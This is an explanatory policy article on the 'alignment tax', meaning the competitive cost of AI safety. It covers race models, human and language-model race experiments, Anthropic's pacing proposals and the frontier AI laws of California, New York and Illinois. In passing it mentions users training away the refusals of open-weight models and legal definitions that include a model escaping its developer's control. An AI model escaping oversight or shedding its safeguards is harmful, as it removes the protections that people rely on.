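# Uniform mandates and public subsidies that remove the competitive penalty of AI safety

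## The competitive cost of safety and the ways to share it

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers did not intend. A large part of it is alignment, which means getting a system to try to do what people want. Safety work takes money, computing power and time, and it can leave the finished product slower or less able. Researchers call these burdens the alignment tax. A company that takes them on may lose ground to one that does not. A government that wants to remove that disadvantage can do so in two basic ways, by making rivals bear the same burdens or by arranging for someone else to pay for the work.

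### The alignment tax

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum where AI safety researchers trade ideas, defines this metaphorical "tax" as the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned alternative. The cost includes developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. The entry describes two extremes. In the best case there is no tax, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. In the worst case, aligning the system destroys all of its usefulness, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none at all. Real systems presumably fall somewhere in between.

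Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk in San Francisco by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, crediting the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the talk, published online as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), Christiano described the tax as the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply competent: "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

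Christiano distinguished two responses to the alignment tax, paying it and reducing it. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarizes paying as both persuading individual actors to accept the cost and setting up the coordination that lets a group accept it together. To reduce the tax, researchers can either advance the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or find ways to align the existing kinds, until the safe version costs so little extra that developers would choose it anyway.

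Government measures can make developers bear the cost of safety together, or they can reduce that cost. A law that binds every developer does the first. Public research funding mostly does the second, because a method published by one university lowers the cost of safety for every company that adopts it, including foreign rivals.

Technical work can greatly reduce the competitive cost of safety by itself. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, reported in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that alignment training sometimes raised a model's scores on standard tests, which amounts to a negative tax. Most of OpenAI's customers also preferred the trained models to raw ones of similar size, so companies don't need a law to make them do this training. But Leike added that the comparison left out content restrictions and other safeguards, which may well impose a tax. *Can the safety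 tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests keeping very expensive safeguards for the few tasks that could end in catastrophe. If 0.1 percent of a system's actions cost 100 times as much as usual, the whole system costs only about 10 percent more. This approach depends on somebody identifying the dangerous 0.1 percent in advance.

The remaining cost takes four forms. Research is a one-off expense, since finding a method that works takes staff and experiments only once, however many customers benefit later. Running costs recur with every use, for example when a second model screens each request for signs of misuse. Delay means that a developer gives up revenue and its lead over rivals while it tests a finished model. Lost capability is the form customers notice, because the model refuses legitimate requests or does some task worse than it could have.

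These forms overlap. Leike proposed measuring lost capability as a running cost: the extra computing power the safer model needs to match the unaligned one. If the safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. *Safety tax functions* adds research and implementation costs together, on the grounds that the two are probably linked in practice.

It still helps to distinguish the forms, because a safety method can carry a small penalty in one and a large penalty in another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* separately considers whether a method competes on cost, on performance and on the date it is ready. For example, it rates value learning, which means training an advanced AI to have human values, as strong on performance and fairly good on cost, but probably late. The forms also differ in what a government can do about them. A grant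 can cover what a developer spent on staff or chips, but only a rule that delays the rival by three months can restore three months of lost lead.

### Absolute cost and competitive penalty

Suppose developers A and B sell access to similar models, and each charges 10 dollars for a certain amount of work. Developer A then adds a screening system that costs 1 dollar for that amount of work, and raises its price to 11 dollars to cover it. A third developer, C, works abroad, charges 10 dollars and does not screen.

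| Situation | A's price | B's price | C's price | A's penalty against B | A's penalty against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A screens alone | 11 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| A law makes A and B screen | 11 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| The government pays for A's screening | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The absolute cost of A's screening is 1 dollar in every row. The competitive penalty is A's safety cost minus a given rival's, so it depends on the rival. Under the law, some customers who would have paid 10 dollars will not pay 11. The domestic market may shrink and A and B may both earn less, but neither has an advantage over the other. Levelling means bringing the difference in their safety costs to zero. The law does not reduce A's penalty against C, and B now has the same penalty, which is called the residual disadvantage.

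The subsidy removes A's penalty against everyone, but it has drawbacks that the table doesn't show. Taxpayers now pay the dollar, and B has no more reason to start screening than it had before. The law applies the same rules to both companies but doesn't guarantee that they face the same costs. If B has better engineers and can screen for 40 cents, A still has a penalty of 60 cents even when both companies fully comply.

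Safety still costs a company money when the competitive penalty is zero. Leike pointed out that even a company without competitors has reasons to avoid a costly alignment method, because a less capable model is worth less to customers and each day of delay loses sales. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many of the harms fall on people other than the company and its customers. When harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, the company that caused it has little incentive to spend money on preventing it. Levelling leaves both problems in place because it deals only with the fear of being undercut.

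Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can switch easily. His example was DALL·E 2, which OpenAI launched with cautious safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and attracted more users, though Leike called this only a correlation because the products also differed in other ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages". Formal models of AI races support the same concern, including the work described in *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence Less Safe*, from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy.

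Competition can also encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a provider that sells other firms access to a language model. Those firms bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. This gives the provider a commercial reason to invest in safety, and competition among the buyers generally raises that investment. The analysis assumes that the buyers are all alike. It also covers only harms to paying customers, which are the easy case because those customers are willing to pay for safety.

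### What the penalty does to voluntary promises

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given the clearest statement of the problem from inside the industry. In its early safety policy, it promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says there that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

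The reason it gives is a collective action problem, in which each party would accept a burden if the others did but loses by going first. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic has also made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

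Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and it has an interest in justifying its decision to loosen a promise. Its policy is therefore weak evidence about the size of the competitive penalty. It is better evidence of how expecting a penalty affects a developer, since Anthropic made its most demanding measures conditional on other developers being required to take them too.

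Anthropic's chief executive went further in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives spur on a race to the bottom, and called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He followed in November with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A slowdown imposes the alignment tax as delay, the form that leaves a developer who acts first and alone most exposed to competitors.

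Some people who accept the diagnosis distrust those offering it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, fully agrees that an unregulated race for market share is likely to end badly, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning that race and objects to letting the industry police itself. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that the big American companies are raising concerns just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that keeps careless companies from gaining an advantage over careful ones can also protect established companies from cheaper competitors, and outsiders may find it hard to tell the two effects apart.

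### Developers and the models they release

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though the legal definition varies from law to law. California's SB 53, for instance, sets a threshold based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anthropic (2025), which endorsed the bill, called the threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that it might not cover some powerful models.

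How a developer releases a model matters as much as who the developer is. A closed model runs only on machines that the developer or a licensed host controls, so that company can screen requests, suspend abusive customers or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it privately and change it. The developer cannot screen that private use or recall the copies, and users can try to train away the model's refusals. Whoever runs a copy can therefore skip safeguards that cost money with every use.

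Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This costs far less than building the ability from scratch. Keeping a model's weights secret does not fully prevent distillation, because a closed model still has to answer its customers. A developer that has paid for both capability and safety can therefore end up competing with a rival that acquired part of the capability for less and skipped the safety spending.

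### Who pays under each instrument

Governments have four main instruments for sharing the cost of safety.

- Binding rules: developers pay to comply, and pass what they can on to customers and investors.
- Paid research: taxpayers fund the search for safety methods, sometimes together with companies or charities.
- Paid computing power: taxpayers buy the chips or the machine time on which researchers do safety work.
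- Purchasing preferences: the government pays as a customer, by accepting a higher price or a narrower choice in order to buy from safer suppliers.

Binding rules are already in force in some places. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, lists three states that have enacted laws on frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois. According to a press release from the office of State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, the law makes companies' voluntary commitments binding in order to create a level playing field. Anthropic made a similar argument for the bill, saying that without it, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

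Rules and subsidies differ partly in who pays for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that audits and fines raise safety spending without new public funds, but cut the profits from using AI and so may slow its adoption. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, at public expense.

Computing power needs separate treatment because a developer's stock of it is limited in the short run. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its machines between improving its models, safety research and serving customers. Any extra safety work has to take machines from one of the other two uses, so either customers get less service or the company's next model arrives later. A rule that reserves a share of computing power for safety therefore imposes one of these losses even though no money changes hands. Publicly funded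 machines could spare the company that choice, provided they add to what it would have had anyway.

All four instruments work best on companies within the government's reach, and two groups of rivals may escape them. The first is foreign developers, especially Chinese ones, whom domestic law may not bind. The second is the makers and users of open-weight models, because most rules about how a company runs its service don't reach a copy on a private machine. The rivals that Stokel-Walker describes belong to both groups.

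Opponents of regulation base their case on this gap. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that President Biden's executive order on AI had held American companies back without asking whether China would do the same. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the remark as an example of the belief, which it rejects, that oversight slows development so much that a country must give up protection to stay competitive. The two sides differ over how much of the competitive penalty a government can remove with rules and money at home, and whether the rest is small enough for a careful developer to bear.

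## How a rule on every developer changes the incentive to cut safety

Suppose two developers, A and B, each earn 10 million dollars a month when neither is ahead. Careful safety work costs a developer 2 million a month and delays its models. If only one developer cuts this work, it releases its models first and takes 3 million of monthly revenue from the other. Cutting also makes a serious accident more likely, which would hurt the whole industry through lost trust or an emergency shutdown. Each developer that cuts therefore adds an expected loss of 2 million a month to each company. The table gives A's monthly profit, then B's.

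| | B keeps safety | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps safety | 8, 8 | 3, 11 |
| A cuts safety | 11, 3 | 6, 6 |

Whatever B does, A earns 3 million more by cutting safety work. It earns 11 million instead of 8 million if B is careful, and 6 million instead of 3 million if B also cuts. B faces the same choice, so both cut and each earns 6 million, although each would earn 8 million if both kept their safety work. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The bottom-right cell, where both cut, is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player gains by changing only its own choice.

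A fine can change that choice if the expected fine, meaning its size multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds the 3 million a developer gains by cutting safety. If the expected fine is 4 million, cutting earns 7 million against a careful rival and 2 million against a careless one, while keeping safety earns 8 million and 3 million. Both developers then keep safety, nobody pays the fine, and each earns 8 million. If the expected fine is only 2 million, both still cut, and each ends up with 4 million. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the fine itself has to exceed 12 million to outweigh the gain from cutting.

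This is the collective action problem that Anthropic describes. Both companies earn more under an effective rule than without one, but a company that goes first is left with 3.

With subsidies included, developer $i$'s competitive penalty against rival $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = c_i - s_i - c_j$$

where $c_i$ is the developer's own safety cost, $s_i$ is any subsidy it receives towards that cost, and $c_j$ is the safety cost that the rival bears. Delay and lost capability enter at their value in money. If A keeps safety while B cuts, A's cost is 5 million, made up of 2 million in spending and 3 million in revenue lost through delay. B's cost is zero, so the penalty is 5 million. A grant that covers A's spending reduces the penalty to 3 million. It also reduces A's gain from cutting to 1 million, but A still cuts, because the grant doesn't bring back the lost time. A rule that imposes the same work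 and the same delay on B raises $c_j$ to 5 million and brings the penalty to zero.

### Racing for a prize under a shared risk

Formal work on this problem in AI goes back to *Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. It models several teams racing to build the first AI, which is assumed to be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team can improve its chance of finishing first by skimping on precautions. At the Nash equilibrium, more teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger of a disaster, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows the more the teams know about each other. One likely reason is that a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to get ahead.

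Those teams gain speed by giving up safety, so a single choice sets both. A real developer decides both how much to spend on safety and how fast to improve its models, and a law can regulate one without regulating the other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats the two separately. Its model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. As in Gan's model of a single company, each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The safety share is fixed at 5 percent, and each developer chooses only its capability research share, $x_n$, which then stays constant. The larger this share, the earlier the month $T(x_n)$ in which the developer reaches the end of the period.

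Developer $n$ tries to maximize

$$U_n = e^{-H}\, e^{-rT(x_n)}\,(\Pi p_n + B)$$

The term $e^{-H}$ is the probability that no catastrophe happens. $H$ is the cumulative hazard from all developers, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys everyone's stake. The middle term discounts later payoffs at a rate of $r$ per month. In the brackets, $B$ is the value that every surviving developer keeps, $\Pi$ is a prize for commercial leadership, and $p_n$ is the developer's chance of winning that prize, which depends only on how early it arrives relative to its rivals. In the calibrated version, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. With two rivals, a developer one year ahead of both has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three were level.

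Delay can reduce the danger by giving safety researchers more time to learn before each advance in capability. Gan defines the value of a month, $V$, as the reduction in cumulative hazard from one extra month of delay. A developer accepts the extra month only if $V$ reaches a certain hurdle.

To find the hurdle, consider what a developer gains and loses by arriving a month sooner. With $N$ developers, each accounts for one $N$th of the industry's hazard, so the cost to the developer that speeds up is $V/N$. Its gain is $r$, from being paid sooner, plus $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$, from better odds of winning the prize. Here $\kappa$ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Setting cost equal to gain and multiplying by $N$ gives

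$$V = r + (N-1)r + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

The hurdle of about 8.3 percent a month has three parts. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 percent. With three developers, what Gan calls the hazard externality adds 0.50 percent, because a catastrophe destroys all three companies' stakes while the developer that speeds up counts only its own. The contest for the prize adds the other 7.5 percent.

If a rule delays all three developers equally, a month of delay is worthwhile to them as a group when it improves safety by as little as 0.25 percent. Someone wins the prize at any common pace, so moving faster together doesn't raise their combined chance of winning, and a joint decision counts what all three have at stake. A racing developer therefore requires 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as the three would if they chose one pace together.

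Gan takes the main calibration targets from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario has three frontier companies, a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed, and a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at that speed.

| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
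| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule on research share | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule in the third row nearly halts capability research. The takeoff period still ends after 69 months because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Gan picks the research share that maximizes the developers' joint payoff, so losses to everyone else don't count. A legislature would find it easier to imagine the version with a 12-month limit, which leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

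### One developer's restraint and a rule for all

If one developer alone cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction achieved when the same limit binds everyone. The proportion is similar under a milder limit of 10 percent, which lowers the risk to 68 percent if one developer adopts it and to 52 percent if all must follow it, so the lone developer achieves 30 percent of the reduction. Some of this shortfall arises because one developer controls only one of three sources of danger. But a voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't solve the problem either, because each would gain by breaking it.

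Gan also tests a rule that makes every developer spend more of its computing power on safety but does not limit speed. Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 percent. Extra safety research makes rapid progress less dangerous, so each additional month of delay removes less risk, while the prize for arriving first stays the same. Developers therefore raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power. Combining the same safety share with a common rule on speed would lower the probability of catastrophe to 4.1 percent.

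Real companies would probably speed up by less than those in Gan's model, because they need revenue from customers to pay for chips. The companies in the model put 25 percent of their computing power into safety and 75 percent into capability research, which leaves none for customers. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the payoff, so these companies lose nothing by abandoning their customers.

Another of Gan's calculations shows how much faster racing reduces the benefit of safety research. If safety research becomes a quarter more productive and nobody changes speed, the risk falls from 75 to 63 percent. Once developers respond by speeding up, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the cases with more productive safety research, this speedup cancels 26 to 34 percent of the improvement. The same logic applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September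 2026 that provides for safety audits but does not limit how fast each company moves.

In the model, the race can also end without any limit on research if every developer publishes its capability findings immediately and in full. All developers then build on one shared frontier, so nobody can get ahead and the contest no longer adds to the hurdle. The hazard externality also disappears, because a developer's research brings everyone's arrival forward and raises everyone's risk in the same proportion. Each developer therefore weighs risk against time exactly as the whole industry would. Only the 0.25 percent for impatience remains in the hurdle, and developers voluntarily choose the 0.06 percent research share.

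Gan presents immediate publication of all research as an ideal case. If findings come out late, the publisher keeps a head start and some of the competition returns. If some research stays private, developers again have a reason to hurry. Foreign rivals can also read whatever is published, an effect the model omits. Real open-weight releases have all three problems.

### How much depends on the assumed numbers

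Gan's calibration is circular in a way that affects the results. Gan assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that the model reproduces this figure. The contest has to account for whatever part of the race impatience and the hazard externality can't explain. As Gan acknowledges, the 7.5 percent is therefore not independent evidence that competition for a prize drives real companies. Gan also assumes that the prize is half of the industry's value. Cutting it to a quarter, with the other inputs unchanged, lowers the share of computing power that racing developers put into capability research to 8.4 percent and the probability of catastrophe to 48.7 percent.

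Gan treats the 75 percent risk as the top of a range and repeats the main comparison with 25 percent.

| Result | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Reduction compared with racing | 69 points | 21 points |
| Racing hurdle, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Racing hurdle as a multiple of the common rule's | 33 | 6.9 |
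| Part of the reduction due to the contest, on average | 65% | 44% |

The last row is an average because the result depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. At the 75 percent baseline, removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39 percent. At the 25 percent baseline, the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap than the contest does, though the common rule still helps a good deal. Gan gives the results on lone restraint and on the 25 percent safety share only for the higher baseline, so their size at the lower one is unknown.

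The model cannot be calibrated to a risk below about 11.8 percent, because no strength of contest makes developers choose the assumed racing speed. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are lower, at 5 to 10 percent. Gan responds that the model describes a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind.

The benefit of delay also depends on the assumption that safety researchers learn something useful in each extra month. If they learn nothing, a slower takeoff only adds months of exposure to dangerous systems, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or under a common rule.

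### When rivals hold back without a rule

In Gan's model, developers set their speed once and can't react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment while watching each other's progress. They find that the firms sometimes restrain themselves without government intervention.

In this model a safety threshold rises steadily at speed $g$, slower than a firm's top speed of 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. Each firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate $\beta$ with its rival's. The result depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarizes how dangerous it is to race ahead from the threshold.

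| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing; permanent restraint breaks down |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or restraint |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Restraint; constant racing breaks down |

For example, when $g = 0.5$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below the lower cutoff, a firm can guarantee itself more by racing than it would get from mutual restraint. Above the upper cutoff, a leading firm gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never slows, because the danger it avoids outweighs the lead it gives up.

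In the middle range, both firms would prefer mutual restraint, but neither can get it by slowing down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down briefly while its rival keeps racing ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. Restraint lasts only when each firm expects the other to respond to its behavior, for instance by holding the safe pace as long as its rival does and racing after any breach. If real developers are in this range, a government might need only modest penalties, since its main job would be to convince each company that the others will hold back.

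Greater patience and faster safety progress both make restraint easier to sustain. The effect of faster progress gives governments a reason to fund safety research beyond sparing companies the expense. But it doesn't guarantee restraint, because when the danger rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium remains possible even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

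All this assumes that the firms can see each other's progress. Real developers use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag $L$ between a firm's progress and its rival's discovery of it. A firm can now race unseen for that long and build a lead of $L(1-g)$, which it keeps even if the rival then races in response. In the middle range of hazard, where cooperation depends on trust, restraint now survives only if the lag is shorter than a critical length, provided that the hazard has a low enough ceiling. Restraint still fails at low hazard and survives at high hazard, whatever the lag.

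In *Racing to the precipice*, by contrast, knowledge of rivals raised the danger. The results seem to differ because its teams decide only once, so they can use information only to judge how far to cut safety. Firms that interact repeatedly can also use it to reward restraint and punish a breach. Companies that release one model after another look more like these firms, which favors transparency.

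Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate the hazard for actual companies, so a government can't use their model to determine which range it is in. The model also has only two firms. In Gan's model, the racing hurdle rises from 5.0 percent a month with two developers to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four, which suggests that voluntary restraint is harder in an industry with more developers.

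### How people and language models play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had pairs of people compete in a simplified race. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending it. Unsafe choices also raised a player's risk of a setback. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

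The data did not support the main hypotheses, which the researchers had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and a separate measure of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. Unsafe play was common even in the 90 percent version, where someone who chose Unsafe in every round and then won had a 90 percent chance of suffering the setback.

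An exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this evidence is weaker because the statistical significance of race position depended on whether the analysis included each player's first move. The researchers looked for these patterns after the planned tests had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

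If people do respond mainly to their rivals, a rule that reassures each developer about the others could work better than a warning about risk. The experiment doesn't test such a rule, since every pair competed under the same conditions. It also differs from the payoff table because two players who both choose Unsafe earn more in a single round than two who both choose Safe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the game for language models, gives the payoffs per round as 2.0 each for Unsafe and 1.0 each for Safe. Only a winner or a tied player faces the setback, which cancels that player's own earnings and doesn't harm the opponent, so the game models the fear of losing a race but not a shared catastrophe.

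Pham and colleagues ran the game with seven language models, in races of two to five players. They first tested whether each model understood the game, and found that a model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. Rewording the same game could change a model's later choices. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play responded quite differently to their rivals, and Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of players. These results are weak evidence of what companies would do. They are mainly a reason not to use language models in place of companies when testing a policy.

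### A developer asks for joint restraint

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something close to Gan's common rule. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said the second needs the whole industry and, for some forms of coordination, government support. He doesn't want training to stop, and argues that coordination would let developers slow down without giving up their commercial position.

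Embedded evaluators address the problem of hidden capabilities, and Fudenberg and Koh mention them as a way to shorten the lag before rivals discover a breach. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. The payoff table supports Karpf, at least where the danger is too low for the companies to police each other. In that case, both developers still cut safety if inspection comes without an adequate fine.

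The second step is complicated by competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the big companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion has some basis in theory, since companies that meet to slow a dangerous race could also fix prices or keep out newcomers. Gan would separate agreements on safety standards and the pace of research from agreements on price or output. A law that set the pace directly would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree.

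In late November, Anthropic, acting alone, delayed initial training of its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay is at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). In Gan's calibration, losing six weeks would lower the chance that one of three evenly matched developers wins only from 33 to about 31 percent. Amodei evidently thinks the race is tighter than that, and Gan's figure can't show whether he is right because it rests on an assumed racing speed.

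Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, while allowing safety work with it immediately. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Anthropic is therefore willing to wait alone for roughly a sixth to a quarter of the time it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. A developer is unlikely to state the competitive penalty much more directly, though the 14-day wait is a voluntary experiment that Anthropic could end.

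Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but objects to the strategy behind it. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good practices will prompt others to improve, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are too low to justify that acceleration, particularly since a company in second place could also set an example.

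Amodei's November principles for legislation combine two kinds of rule. Risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators mainly make developers do comparable safety work. The waiting period, and thresholds that would block models whose safety lags behind their capability, slow down launches. The payoff table shows why a law with only the first kind could fail to stop developers from rushing. Suppose the law makes A and B each spend the 2 million on safety, which halves the expected harm from a rushed launch to 1 million for each company, but lets them launch as early as they like. A developer that rushes still takes 3 million from a rival that doesn't, so both rush and each earns 6 million, as they did with no law.

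## What binding requirements demand of developers

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. None of the three states specifies how much safety work the plan must contain or makes a developer wait before launching a model. European law goes further, as do several proposals in California and Washington. The duties in these laws and proposals fall into four groups, which affect different parts of the alignment tax.

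| Duty | Cost it can equalize | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety plans and incidents | Staff time for writing and reporting | Law in California and the EU; New York and Illinois follow from 2027 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | Evaluators, computing power, some delay | Law in the EU; proposed in California |
| Obey an order that blocks or withdraws a model | Delay and lost sales | Possible under EU law; proposed in California and the US Senate |
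| Install safeguards that meet an outside standard | Running costs and lost capability | EU law requires developers to reduce serious risks; the three states leave the choice to developers |

### Publishing a safety plan

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which the law defines by training compute and annual revenue. Each of these companies must publish a framework describing how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of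 Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use.

These requirements cover only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

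Suppose developer A commits in its framework to outside testing that costs 20 million dollars, while developer B commits to an internal review that costs 1 million. Each also spends 200,000 dollars writing and publishing its documents. SB 53 equalizes only the documentation cost, so A still has a competitive penalty of 19 million dollars, even though B fully complies with the law.

The law may discourage demanding frameworks. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, so a company can lower its risk by promising less. It can also weaken an existing framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

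On the other hand, a company can no longer secretly drop a published promise. B must follow its framework until it openly changes it, and A will learn of any change within a month. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, detecting breaches sooner can make mutual restraint easier to sustain, so disclosure could help even though it sets no standard.

The law also raises costs most for the companies that previously disclosed the least. California's legislators found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but some reported too little. Anthropic, which had already published a plan, supported the bill. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless amended.

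Supporters of this approach think it is too early to write stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too soon may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions while producing evidence for later laws. AEI likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments support beginning with disclosure, but neither shows that disclosure removes much of the competitive penalty.

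New York and Illinois largely copied California's law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins compares the three states' laws in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
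| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
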